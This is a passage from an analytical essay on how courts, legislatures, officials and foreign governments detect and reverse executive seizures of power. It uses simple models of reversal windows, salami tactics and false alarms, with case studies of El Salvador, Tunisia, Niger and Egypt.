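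Moe and Howell argue that judges have reason to be careful with presidents because courts rely on the executive to enforce their rulings. A higher authority can step in if a school board defies a court, but no higher executive can make a president comply. Presidents also appoint federal judges and can favor candidates who take a broad view of presidential power. Moe and Howell therefore expect the Supreme Court to uphold most unilateral actions or avoid ruling on them, while striking down some very unpopular ones, which protects its reputation for independence. They still consider the Court a greater threat to presidents than Congress is, because nine justices can agree far more easily than hundreds of legislators.

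*Interim Orders, the Presidency, and Judicial Supremacy*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, likewise treats presidential threats of defiance as an influence on the Court, which sometimes accommodates short-term political threats to preserve its long-term power. The record since January 2025 fits this only in part. States United's *Executive (Dis)Order* counts 292 executive orders that Trump issued through October 22, 2026, and reports that courts have invalidated several of the most prominent initiatives. The Supreme Court also ruled against him on tariffs, one of his main policies. But it sided with the administration in most applications for interim orders, as Executive Functions' *The Powerful, Resilient, Independent Supreme Court* notes, and it did so while open defiance was a serious possibility. Justices don't announce when they are avoiding a confrontation, so it is hard to tell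 whether those rulings reflect caution or agreement with the administration.

Whoever seized power also needs to be obeyed. Soldiers can hold an empty island by staying there, but a decree takes effect only if clerks, police officers and tax collectors carry it out every day. A domestic seizure is therefore rarely as complete as a territorial one, and officials can still undo it by withdrawing their cooperation. But most officials keep working for whoever occupies the office and pays their salaries. After a few months, stopping would mean breaking a routine and admitting that their earlier cooperation was a mistake.

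### A model of the reversal window

A simple model illustrates how these factors interact with time. It adds a time variable to the earlier calculation about land, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a check values reversing an act at *B*. Reversal costs *c* at the moment of completion and *h* more for each day that passes. All of these are in the same units, which could stand for money, effort or political risk. After *t* days, reversal costs *c* + *ht*, and it is worth doing as long as that is less than *B*. The reversal window, in days, is therefore:

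W = (B − c) / h

Let *E* be the number of days for which the act was visible before completion, and *L* the check's reaction lag. The lag starts at the first visible sign, so the response takes effect *L* − *E* days after completion. The check succeeds if that falls within the window:

L < E + W

With *B* = 100, *c* = 20 and *h* = 2, the window is 40 days. A check with a lag of 63 days succeeds if the preparations were visible for 30 days, because it responds 33 days after completion, when reversal costs 86. If they were visible for only one day, it responds 62 days after completion, when reversal costs 144, more than the value the check places on it.

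The table varies one thing at a time from the sudden act. *B* is 100 throughout.

| Act | E | c | h | W | E + W | Check with a 63-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible for a month | 30 | 20 | 2 | 40 | 70 | Succeeds |
| Sudden | 1 | 20 | 2 | 40 | 41 | Fails |
| Sudden, costlier to undo from the start | 1 | 60 | 2 | 20 | 21 | Fails |
| Sudden, hardens twice as fast | 1 | 20 | 4 | 20 | 21 | Fails |
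| Sudden, further steps frozen at completion | 1 | 20 | 0 | No limit | No limit | Succeeds |

Faster execution reduces the warning a check gets before an act is complete, but it doesn't shorten the window for responding afterward. Cutting execution time from 30 days to one removes 29 days of warning, while cutting it from one day to one minute removes less than a day more. With a 40-day window, a check that can respond within that time still succeeds, even if AI systems carry out the whole act in seconds.

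Speed shortens the window only if it also raises *c* or *h*. A president who shuts an agency might sell its buildings at the same time, which would raise *c*, the initial cost of reversal. Dismissing the staff faster over the following weeks would raise *h*, the daily increase in that cost. If *c* reaches *B*, a response can work only before the act is complete, as with the smashed tiles of the Firestone factory.

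Unilateral acts become hard to reverse at very different rates. Foster, in a paper on why some unilateral policies persist, compares two American examples. A rule that denies federal money to organizations that promote access to abortion abroad has changed with the president's party since Ronald Reagan introduced it. The Obama administration's decision not to enforce federal drug law against state-approved cannabis markets proved much harder to undo. Attorney General Jeff Sessions formally withdrew the policy in January 2018, but two years later enforcement had not visibly resumed. By then the policy had allowed an industry to grow that had money and could defend it politically, which made it harder to reverse even though nothing had been physically destroyed and no law had changed.

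A freeze on further steps, such as a court order, sets *h* to zero, so the cost stops rising and the check can take as long as it needs. The freeze has its own lag and must take effect while reversal is still worthwhile. If it comes ten days after completion, the cost stays at 40, and a decision many months later can still succeed. In practice a freeze rarely stops all hardening, because dismissed staff, for example, still need new jobs. If officials obeyed an imperfect order that cut *h* from 2 to 0.5 on day 10, the window would close on day 130 instead of day 40.

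The lag and the warning time often depend on each other, although the model treats them as independent. A sudden coup with tanks outside parliament comes with little warning, but everyone understands it at once, so the lag may also be shorter. If the lag in the example fell from 63 days to 35, the check would succeed against the sudden act after all. A slow takeover can succeed despite years of warning if nobody agrees on what the signs mean.

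The model also leaves out deterrence. A planner who expects a reversal, or a prison sentence after one, may never begin, so a check can be effective without responding. The model doesn't include uncertainty either. Judges and legislators don't know *B*, *c* or *h*, and an attempt at reversal can fail. If a reversal had a 60 percent chance of working, the expected benefit in the example would fall from 100 to 60 and the window from 40 days to 20. Several checks acting together might improve those odds, but each may wait for another to act first.

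Finally, the model assumes that those who can check the president want the act undone. If the president's supporters control the legislature, its *B* may be lower than *c*, or even negative if members welcome the act. The window then never opens, and the legislature will not reverse the act however quickly it can meet.

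## Salami tactics and response thresholds

A reversal window can also never open because an act is too small to be worth undoing. Each check has a response threshold, which is the size or clarity an act must have before that check will respond. A leader who wants a great deal of power can take it in pieces, keeping each piece below every check's threshold.

The term "salami tactics" comes from domestic politics. In the late 1940s, the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of getting his rivals to abandon more and more of their party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". Richard Maass's *Salami Tactics* traces the idea from Rákosi to Thomas Schelling, who applied it to the Cold War. Schelling described an intruder who starts "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and advances gradually, so that the defender never faces a challenge dramatic enough to trigger its commitment.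 If the defender does object, the intruder can call the trespass a mistake and withdraw without embarrassment.

Rákosi weakened the people who might have resisted him, whereas Schelling's intruder didn't weaken the defender but avoided giving it a reason to fight. A leader dismantling a constitution can do both by forcing out a judge over a minor matter, since that judge can't rule on a major one later.

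### Maass's model

Maass defines salami tactics by four features: a lasting rivalry, a fait accompli, a gain limited enough to avoid major retaliation, and the prospect of doing it again. The actor doesn't need to plan the whole series, and a failed first attempt still counts. Inside a state, the lasting rivalry is the hardest feature to find. Opposition parties are a leader's rivals, but judges are not supposed to be, and they have reason to avoid looking like rivals.

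The model has two stages. The taker decides whether to act, and the rival then decides whether to accept the result or retaliate. Acceptance costs the rival what it has just lost, *i*, plus whatever further losses it expects, *x*. Retaliation costs *r* and reverses the act with probability *v*, so the rival pays *r* and still expects to lose (1 − *v*)(*i* + *x*). Accepting is therefore the better choice when:

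r > v(i + x)

Five conditions make the tactic attractive. Retaliating would be damaging for the rival, the act would be easy to carry out and hard to reverse, the rival has little fear of further losses, and the taker expects further gains. The last two conditions can both hold only if the rival underestimates what the taker intends or what a first success will make possible.

Maass illustrates this with the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. President James Madison sent agents to stir up rebellions there, and used the disorder to justify annexing the districts around Baton Rouge in 1810 and Mobile in 1813. Another of his agents gathered rebels in East Florida. When Britain protested, Madison disavowed the agent but told Georgia's governor not to make the rebels give the land back. Spain ceded Florida in 1819 in return for a firm border farther west. Six years later John Quincy Adams,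 who had negotiated that border, told the American envoy in Mexico to try to move it.

Maass chose both cases, Florida and Russia's actions in Georgia and Ukraine, because they fit the model closely, so they illustrate its logic but don't test it.

### The five conditions inside a state

The strongest forms of domestic retaliation, such as a general strike or a government shutdown, hurt many people who had no part in the dispute. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) describes the choice American Democrats faced in March 2025. The Trump administration was closing agencies that Congress had created and refusing to spend money that Congress had appropriated. The party's Senate leader still helped avoid a shutdown, which angered many supporters. Democrats did not unite behind threatening a partial shutdown until January 2026, after immigration officers had killed two American citizens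 in Minneapolis.

An act is hard to reverse if it changes who decides whether to reverse it. For example, newly appointed judges may hear the challenge to their own appointment. Such steps are also easy for a leader with a disciplined majority, who may need to win only one vote in parliament.

When a government gives a plausible legal reason for a step, its opponents are less likely to fear further losses. In 2010, Türkiye's government put 26 constitutional amendments to a referendum as a single package. Most were uncontroversial, but several made it easier to fill the judiciary with loyalists, which the government denied wanting to do. According to Somer and McCoy, many supporters of democracy weighed the amendments one by one and voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes".

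The expectation of further gains may matter even more inside a state than between states. Losing an island usually leaves the victim's army intact, but a court that has lost its independent judges can't block the next step. In the model's terms, each slice can lower *v* for all later ones.

### Ten losses of 5

Suppose a leader takes ten steps, and the opposition loses 5 units from each. A response always works, but the opposition loses 8 units by making one. No single step is worth answering, because 8 is more than 5, yet after ten unanswered steps the opposition has lost 50.

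Opponents who expected all ten steps would respond to the first if that would stop the rest. The other nine steps are worth 45, so a response is worthwhile if opponents see more than a 1 in 15 chance that those steps will follow. If a response works only half the time, that chance has to be above about 1 in 4. Salami tactics therefore work only if opponents doubt that more steps are coming or that a response would prevent them. The second doubt is reasonable if the leader can try again after each defeat, since opponents would then lose 80 by answering all ten steps and save only 50.

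Opponents could also wait and undo several steps together. The table shows the cost of undoing the whole series if each earlier step adds 0, 4 or 6 to that cost.

| Steps taken | Total loss | Cost if earlier steps add nothing | Cost if each adds 4 | Cost if each adds 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| 5 | 25 | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| 10 | 50 | 8 | 44 | 62 |

If earlier steps add nothing to the cost of reversal, a response is worthwhile by the second step. If they add 4 each, it becomes worthwhile at the fifth. If they add 6 each, it never does, because every step adds more to the cost of reversal than to the loss. So for a leader to succeed, the steps must be small, and those already taken must become hard to reverse quickly enough that nobody wants to reopen them.

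### Disagreement over the line

The example treats the opposition as one person with one threshold. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) instead models the policing of rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. Rulers respect limits only when it is in their interest, which generally requires enough citizens to react to the same violation. Because citizens differ, this is hard to arrange without some central coordination. For example, a president might close critical newspapers while cutting taxes for business owners. The journalists think the president has crossed a line, but they can't win without the business owners, who have just gained from the tax cut. When the president later turns on the owners, there may be no critical newspapers left to support them.

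People who want to protect democracy can disagree about how to do it. Somer and McCoy find three camps in Türkiye's 2010 referendum. Some voters thought the good amendments outweighed the bad. Others saw an imminent threat, and a few of them called for a general strike or a boycott. A third group was just as suspicious of the government but voted yes, fearing that a defeat would make it more authoritarian. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) likewise conclude from sixteen cases that incremental abuses divide and disorient oppositions.

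Opponents agree more easily once the threat is plain, but by then they may have wasted their best chances. Venezuela's opposition tried to remove President Hugo Chávez through a coup and a general strike in 2002 and 2003. It then boycotted the 2005 legislative elections, which helped his party gain complete control of the legislature. The opposition parties did not unite to win a legislative supermajority until 2015. *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?* describes a similar general pattern in which opponents are cautious at first because they are uncertain, but have less reason for moderation over time, which makes a breakdown more likely.

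Legislators may also accept an expansion of executive power because they might want the executive to have that power in a future emergency, as in a model by Howell and co-authors reviewed in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024). If the executive later asks for more, refusing leaves the earlier expansion in place, so each concession becomes the new starting point.

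### When voters accept the steps

Luo and Przeworski (2019), in *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities*, ask how people can lose a democracy through steps that they don't resist in time. In their model, incumbents can repeatedly make themselves harder to vote out. On the "populism" route, voters understand this but accept it because they much prefer the incumbent to any likely challenger. On the "polarization" route, voters oppose the incumbent however bad the challenger is, so the incumbent can stay in office only by eroding democracy. In the model, democracy is safe when the competing politicians are neither very attractive nor very unattractive to voters.

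Grillo and Prato (2021), in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, assume that voters judge a leader against what they expected. A leader who attacks a democratic norm makes voters fear worse to come, and can then win support from relieved voters by stopping short. Voters who expect a loss of 10 can welcome a loss of 6, even though it would have infuriated them a year earlier. Backsliding can therefore happen even if the leader and most voters dislike it. In this model the alarming step comes first, the reverse of Schelling's gradual intrusion.

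Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, tested whether the order of a governor's actions affects voters' willingness to remove the governor. In the experiment, 4,234 American adults read about an imaginary governor who shared their party and policy views and took six actions, three months apart. After each action, they said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election. Some read that the governor began by barring election officials from accepting money from nonprofit groups and ended by proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission. Others read about the same six actions in reverse order.

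After the first action, 30 percent of those who saw the mildest one would have removed the governor, compared with 52 percent of those who saw the most severe. Starting with the mildest action therefore delayed votes for removal. An irregular order worked about as well for the governor. By the sixth action, however, more than 80 percent had voted for removal at least once, whatever the order.

This supports the main objection to salami tactics, that slicing takes time and reveals a pattern. In Maass's formula, every slice gives the rival a reason to raise *x*. Most people in Yeung's experiment eventually became willing to respond, but a recall election was always available to them, and none of the governor's actions affected it. A real leader could use the first year to make removal harder, so people may no longer have the means to respond once they are willing. Yeung's governor also offered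 no justification for any of the actions, whereas real leaders nearly always do.

### El Salvador

El Salvador's new Legislative Assembly, controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party, first met on May 1, 2021. It removed the five judges of the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber and then the attorney general, each time with 64 of 84 votes, according to Alvarado, Arauz and Lazo in *Bukele's Legislative Assembly Ousts Supreme Court Magistrates and Attorney General*. The legislators' legal argument was that the judges had abused their power when reviewing pandemic decrees, as Hernández (2021) explains in *The Mass Removal of Constitutional Judges in El Salvador*. The judges ruled their own removal unconstitutional, but police escorted the replacements to their offices anyway.

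This was a single large fait accompli that disabled the main legal check on the president within a few hours. Opposition politicians and Salvadoran experts understood it at once and called it a "technical coup". By May 5, a UN expert on judicial independence had condemned the lack of due process, according to OHCHR (2021), the UN human rights office. The removals stood because the people who objected had too little power to reverse them. Persuasion's *Telltale Signs of Democratic Backsliding* reports that Bukele's party had just beaten its main rival by more than 54 percentage points.

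Later in 2021, judges selected by Bukele's party ruled that a president could serve a second consecutive term, despite a constitutional ban. Bukele won that term easily in 2024, as AP (2025) reported. The ruling is better understood as a result of the May removals than as an independent step, because replacing the judges had made it easy for Bukele to obtain. It resembled a slice in that it came from the court responsible for interpreting the ban, but a second term is a large gain.

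The clearest slice came on January 28, 2025, when El Salvador's Assembly ratified a change to Article 248 that let a single legislature both approve and ratify constitutional amendments, according to El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025). Until then, an amendment needed the approval of two consecutive legislatures, which gave voters a say in between. The change did not extend anyone's term, and it probably looked like a technicality to most people. Clayton, who studies public opinion on backsliding, suggests that citizens' weak ability to anticipate power grabs may explain how leaders get away with undermining democracy. Some observers did see the danger, including Amnesty International, which warned about the reform in May 2024 and again in February 2025, according to its *El Salvador* (2025).

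Six months after that ratification, on July 31, the Assembly voted 57 to 3 to allow indefinite presidential re-election, extend terms from five years to six, and abolish runoff elections. International IDEA's *Legislative Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election* (2025) notes that the Assembly ratified the package without debate and shortened Bukele's current term so that the changes could take effect in 2027. This was another large fait accompli, completed in one night. Under the old rule, the package would have had to wait for a newly elected legislature.

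The election is due on February 28, 2027. In August, Colón and Ramazzini (2026) reported in *Bukele Seeks Third Term in February Facing No Opposition* that only two opposition candidates had come forward, and that their parties were together expected to win less than 3 percent of the vote. Bukele filed his candidacy in November.

Salami tactics therefore explain only part of what happened. Bukele's party made its boldest move first, and the small step in January 2025 mattered because it prepared another large one. Bukele's popularity fits Luo and Przeworski's populism route, but it doesn't show that his voters knowingly accepted each step.

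### What opponents can do about slicing

One remedy is to make responses less harmful to the side that responds. In the earlier example, if that harm were 4 instead of 8, every loss of 5 would be worth answering. Maass recommends that states prepare limited, nonmilitary forms of retaliation and consider taking something in return. Similarly, a legislature could hold up an appointment or refuse a budget request instead of shutting down the government.

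However, opponents who respond often can lose credibility. In a model by Miller that Grillo and colleagues review, opposition leaders take office if the public rises against the incumbent, so they have a reason to raise false alarms. Making the public readier to mobilize can then lead the opposition to raise the alarm too often, and the incumbent to attempt more power grabs in response.

Opponents can also judge each step by how much it adds to the steps before it. The alarmed voters in Türkiye did this when they read the judicial amendments alongside the government's earlier appointments and statements. But people can interpret the same record differently, and a leader will offer an innocent explanation for every step. Somer and McCoy think that agreeing on how to interpret the threat may matter even more than interpreting it correctly. That fits Weingast's account, in which people need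 to react together.

Announcing a line in advance gives everyone the same signal, but it also lets the leader know how far it is safe to go. In the example with ten steps, a leader who heard a promise to answer any single loss of 6 or more would know that losses of 5 are safe. In another model that Grillo and colleagues review, Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg consider voters who can't distinguish a secret autocrat from a leader who only wants radical policies. The voters will tolerate institutional reform up to some limit. In one outcome, both kinds of leader propose exactly the most that voters will accept, so voters learn nothing from the proposal about which kind they have.

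A threshold on total losses works better. If opponents promise to respond once their losses exceed 12, the leader can take two steps of 5 but not a third of that size, so opponents lose at most 12 instead of 50. The leader will believe the promise only if responding would still be worthwhile for opponents at that point. A vague threshold makes it harder for the leader to stop just short, but it gives opponents more room to argue about whether a step has crossed it. Automatic triggers can avoid that argument, though someone still has to choose the threshold.

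Opponents can also set a much lower threshold for steps that weaken the checks themselves. A change to the amendment procedure may harm nobody on the day it passes, so *i* is close to zero, while *x* is very large. El Salvador's opposition had too few seats to block the Article 248 reform in 2025. Where opponents still have the votes or an independent court, such a change deserves a stronger response than its immediate effect would justify.

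## Why seizures of power are recognized late

Courts, legislatures and allies may be slow to recognize a seizure of power because they lack the facts, because their members disagree about what the facts amount to, or because nobody will say publicly what most of them think. More information helps mainly in the first case.

A few hours without the facts can strongly affect a coup. On July 20, 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the government. While his fate was unclear, the plotters' claim that the whole army had joined them influenced many other officers. Orbach (2017) describes in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* how even the plotters' supporters began to desert after the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced on the radio that Hitler was alive.

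People can disagree for a long time about whether a seizure of power has taken place, as they did in Tunisia after July 2021, when the president closed parliament and cited the constitution as his authority. Formal recognition can also come late when there is little to disagree about. In Niger, officers announced their coup on state television on July 26, 2023, but the US government did not formally call it a coup until October 10.

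### Private doubts and common knowledge

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose 100 officials receive an order that each privately thinks is unlawful. Each will refuse only if they expect at least 60 others to refuse, because the government can't punish that many. If a lawyer writes to each official separately to confirm that the order is unlawful, they all become surer of the law but learn nothing about what their colleagues think or will do, so all 100 may still obey.

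If the lawyer instead tells all 100 officials in one room, each sees the others hear it. Refusing then looks safer, even if nobody has changed their opinion of the order. A public label can have the same effect when everyone already has private doubts.

Plotters can use common knowledge too. Good Authority notes that Naunihal Singh's account of coups as coordination games owes much to Michael Chwe's work. In a 2019 interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh explained that a broadcast works because every officer knows the others have heard it. An officer who sees a tweet can't tell how many colleagues have seen it, and tweets spread too slowly to be useful because "coups happen in hours".

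Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh studied seven attempts in Ghana closely, and most of the officers interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side and to keep their soldiers out of a pointless fight. Across the larger dataset, coups led by senior generals succeeded more often. Singh argues that this is because generals can more easily make success look certain, although high rank also brings other advantages.

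The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is a harder test, because the plotters had the top commanders on their side. By Singh's account, Boris Yeltsin's supporters spread exaggerated reports that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and canceled an attack on the parliament at the last moment.

Other cases fit the theory less well. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz points to a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that Singh thinks nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled the message. It collapsed when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested the plotters, which suggests that loyalty mattered more. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized the state broadcaster but failed. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through a phone, and the main opposition parties denounced the coup.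 Orbach concludes that seizing one station is no longer enough in a country with many sources of news.

Orbach also objects that Singh underrates ideology and civilians. In February 1936, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and the army's leaders were divided on the first day. The emperor then ordered them to put the revolt down, and it collapsed within days. The case can also support Singh's theory, because officers knew that their colleagues revered the emperor and could infer from his order what the others were likely to do. On that reading, a label is most effective when it comes from someone people expect everyone else to obey. Foreign governments rarely have that authority, and their statements often come after the officers have chosen sides.

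### Labels that carry a penalty

Section 7008, a US law, bars many kinds of aid to a government after the military deposes a "duly elected head of government" or plays a decisive role in deposing one. The Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025) explains that officials have no deadline for deciding whether a coup has happened. Once they apply the restriction, they can fully lift it only after a democratically elected government takes office. Sudan has been under the restriction since 1989.

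Egypt's army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, on July 3, 2013. More than three weeks later, the State Department's spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, told reporters, "We have determined that we do not need to make a determination." *If You Think You Had a Bad Day on Friday* (Wittes, 2013) reprinted the exchange. Psaki said that continuing aid was in the national interest and acknowledged that a finding of a coup would be "a certain trigger".

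The United States never issued a finding on Egypt. To apply some pressure without using the word "coup", it held back four fighter jets that Egypt had already paid for. Congress later passed special language allowing aid to Egypt to continue.

In Niger, members of the presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum on July 26, 2023. In August the State Department called this an "extra-constitutional attempt to seize power". The US government paused nearly $200 million in aid on August 5, ten days after the coup began. The State Department did not formally declare a coup until October 10, 76 days after it began, when it suspended the same aid under Section 7008.

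Harrison (2023), in *Impacts of Section 7008, the ‘Coup Restriction’, on U.S. Policy in Niger*, explains that the word "coup" has no legal effect. The restriction applies as soon as the military deposes an elected leader, but someone still has to conclude that this has happened. Harrison thought US officials were treating the coup in Niger as unfinished in case diplomacy could reverse it. They had done much the same in Burkina Faso in 2022, where they applied the label 26 days after the coup began.

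Before a government formally recognizes a coup, it can offer to resume paused aid if the officers back down. That offer is much harder to make once the law requires an elected government first. Waiting didn't work in Niger, where one of the generals said that sovereignty was worth the loss of American aid. It also uses up the period when a reversal is most likely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* advises that success often requires quick and decisive action.

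The 76-day delay in labeling the takeover in Niger a coup probably did less harm than one might expect from its length, because much of the aid had stopped by day ten and West African governments had threatened force within days. The delay mainly postponed the American commitment not to restore normal aid until Niger had an elected government.

When a label triggers a severe penalty that is hard to lift, it has more force, but officials also have more reason to avoid using it. After soldiers exiled the president of Honduras in 2009, the US State Department called it a coup but not a "military coup", the term then used in the title of the aid law. The department suspended aid anyway and kept its freedom to resume some programs. After Niger's 2010 coup, it suggested that the deposed president no longer counted as duly elected because he had extended his own rule. Officials also avoided the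 word "coup" in 2021, when a military council took over Chad after the president died in battle.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the secretary of state to waive the restriction for individual programs, partly to make labeling more consistent. Some congressional staff told Harrison they hoped the waiver would also make officials more open about coups. Officials were just as evasive about Niger the following summer, although one case can't show that the waiver made no difference. Officials first used the waiver in 2024, for maritime security aid to Gabon.

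Avoiding the label "coup" can also weaken deterrence. At the Egypt briefing, a reporter suggested that officers elsewhere would stop fearing an aid cutoff if Washington applied the law selectively. Officers in strategically important countries would have the most reason to expect an exception.

### Tunisia's disputed emergency

On July 25, 2021, President Kais Saied of Tunisia dismissed the prime minister, suspended parliament and lifted its members' immunity from prosecution. Soldiers kept legislators out of the building. Saied, who had taught constitutional law, cited Article 80 of the constitution, which gave the president emergency powers if the country faced imminent danger. The speaker of parliament called it a coup, while people frustrated by the economy and the pandemic celebrated in the streets.

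Article 80 gave Saied a legal argument, but it also required parliament to remain in session during an emergency. After 30 days, legislators could ask the Constitutional Court whether the emergency still existed. Tunisia had never set up that court, so no court could rule on that question.

The American law, Section 7008, also fits the case awkwardly. Saied deposed the head of government by decree with the army's help, but he was an elected civilian president acting against other elected officials. The Congressional Research Service does not include Tunisia among the countries subject to the law. It asks whether Congress should extend the law to civilian leaders who evade term limits, which would cover some self-coups but not Saied's actions in July 2021.

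In September 2021, Tunisian President Kais Saied gave himself the power to legislate by decree. In February 2022 he dissolved the council that oversaw judges, in March he dissolved parliament, and in July he won a referendum on a new constitution. With each step, his intentions became clearer, but the people who might have stopped him had less power to do so.

In July 2021, soldiers closed Tunisia's parliament, which Article 80 of the constitution required to stay open. A reasonable observer might have thought that Saied would reopen it after a month. Foreign governments and Tunisian lawyers could still have objected to the violation on the first day, without settling whether Saied's actions were a coup. That narrower claim would have been much easier to defend.

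### What democracy measurement can detect

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, is the best-known attempt to track such changes systematically. It uses ratings from thousands of experts and publishes data each spring for the previous calendar year. The data for 2021 came out in March 2022, more than seven months after Saied suspended parliament. Our World in Data's *Democratic change* (2026) is due for its next update in March 2027, so an event from January 2026 will take about 14 months to appear there.

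Slow declines take longer to identify. The *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook* (Edgell, Maerz and colleagues, 2020) defines an episode of autocratization as a sustained fall on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. The index must fall by at least 0.01 in the first year and by at least 0.10 in total. One way an episode can end is if five years pass without another fall of 0.01.

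A country losing 0.03 a year would have lost only 0.09 after three years, so its decline would not qualify as an episode until the fourth year's data came out. The dataset would then date the episode from the first year, which makes the decline look more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. Democratic breakdown can take even longer to confirm. Under the 2020 rules, a country that becomes an autocracy but still holds elections counts as a democracy until it has stayed autocratic for five years or held a national election under autocratic conditions.

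Annual coding can still register a large, fast change. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) finds that the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025 and that its score for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third in one year. V-Dem may revise these scores, because it recalculates the whole dataset every year. The scores are also published too late to help a judge or legislator who must decide within a week.

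Some scholars also question whether the experts are measuring the right thing. Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade in more objective indicators, such as whether ruling parties lose elections. Ruling parties had lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s. Leaders reached a term limit in 234 cases from 2000 to 2018. They made a serious attempt to evade it in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over time. The number of journalists in jail had risen, but fewer were being killed.

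Little and Meng suggest two explanations for the gap. News coverage of backsliding may have made experts more pessimistic, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that objective indicators miss. They think pessimism explains at least some of it, though they don't rule out a real decline.

In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and other V-Dem scholars respond to the concern that ratings fell because experts had become gloomier. If that were so, many experts should also have lowered their earlier ratings. Fewer than 1.4 percent had changed any rating since 2019 on the indicators behind the electoral index, and those changes weren't systematically more pessimistic. Only 32 countries clearly declined from 2012 to 2022, while more than 100 showed no clear change, a pattern that is hard to explain by gloom about every country. The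 scholars concede that V-Dem's statistical model probably couldn't correct for experts who all became stricter at once.

Knutsen and colleagues also argue that objective indicators depend on judgment. In one election dataset that Little and Meng used, pairs of coders agreed 83 percent of the time on average. Freedom House, which publishes another set of expert ratings, responded in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*. It attributes the dispute between the two sides to the range of indicators each uses. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues propose a compromise, which is to predict expert scores from observable features alone.

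Objective indicators are easier to defend than expert judgments, but many of them are slow. For example, an indicator of whether ruling parties lose elections can change only when an election is held. None of the 12 indicators in Little and Meng's combined index directly measures judicial independence, so the removal of El Salvador's constitutional judges in 2021 would not have registered by itself. Experts can detect such an act sooner, but with a greater risk of false alarms.

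### False alarms

Suppose 2 percent of alarming acts begin a real seizure of power, and a detector flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 alarming acts, 20 begin a seizure, and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the other 980, so only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about 16 percent, are correct.

The chance of a real seizure still rises from 2 percent to 16 percent after an alarm. The table shows the effects that different improvements would have.

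| Detector | Alarms that are right | Real seizures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 90% |
| Catches every real seizure | 17% | 100% |
| Wrongly flags 5% of other acts | 27% | 90% |
| Wrongly flags 1% of other acts | 65% | 90% |
| Must agree with a second, independent detector | 62% | 81% |

Detecting more of the real seizures barely reduces errors, because nearly all errors are false alarms about harmless acts, which are far more common. Requiring a second expert to agree reduces errors a lot, but only if the two experts make their mistakes independently. Experts who all read the same alarming news don't make independent mistakes, so Little and Meng's concern matters even if they are wrong about the global trend.

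The figure of 2 in 100 is invented. For a rough comparison, *Coups and Regimes* counts 491 coup attempts since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years, or about 4 percent. This is a rate per country per year, because nobody knows how many alarming acts there were and so a rate per act can't be calculated.

Whether to respond to a 16 percent alarm depends on how much harm each mistake would do. With 98 false alarms for every 18 real ones, responding at once makes sense if waiting during a real seizure would do more than about 5.4 times as much harm as responding to a false alarm. In the earlier model of the reversal window, each day of delay did 2 units of harm by making an act harder to undo, so waiting ten days would do 20. If ten days were enough to learn whether the alarm was real, responding at once would be worthwhile only if responding to a false alarm did less than about 3.7 units of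 harm.

Waiting makes more sense when an act becomes harder to reverse only gradually and the facts will soon be clearer. A coup calls for an immediate response because officers may choose sides within hours. Waiting is also a poor choice when the missing information will never arrive. In Tunisia, for example, legislators could have waited indefinitely for a ruling from a court that didn't exist.

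Opponents would also lose credibility if they responded to every alarm, because the public would hear more than five false alarms from this detector for every real one.

Those who check a leader's power can limit the harm from a mistaken response by starting with steps that are easy to reverse. Legislators can demand to meet, lawyers can publish the exact rule that a leader has broken, and a foreign government can pause a payment, as the United States did ten days after Niger's coup began. A 16 percent chance of a seizure of power may justify any of these steps, but a general strike or a military intervention would need much stronger evidence.

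## Courts and interim relief

Judges can also take an easily reversed first step by granting interim relief. These temporary orders often decide who wins in practice, because by the final ruling a disputed building may be finished, or an official kept out of office may have missed a year of decisions.

### The orders and the tests

A challenge to the US government usually starts before a single district judge. The quickest order is a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts 14 days. A judge can issue one within hours, if necessary without hearing the government. A preliminary injunction follows argument from both sides and can last until final judgment. The government can then ask the court of appeals for a stay pending appeal. If that fails, it can ask the Supreme Court, which responds with an interim order, usually without a hearing and often with little explanation. Appeals judges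 and justices can also grant an administrative stay, a pause meant to give them time to read the papers.

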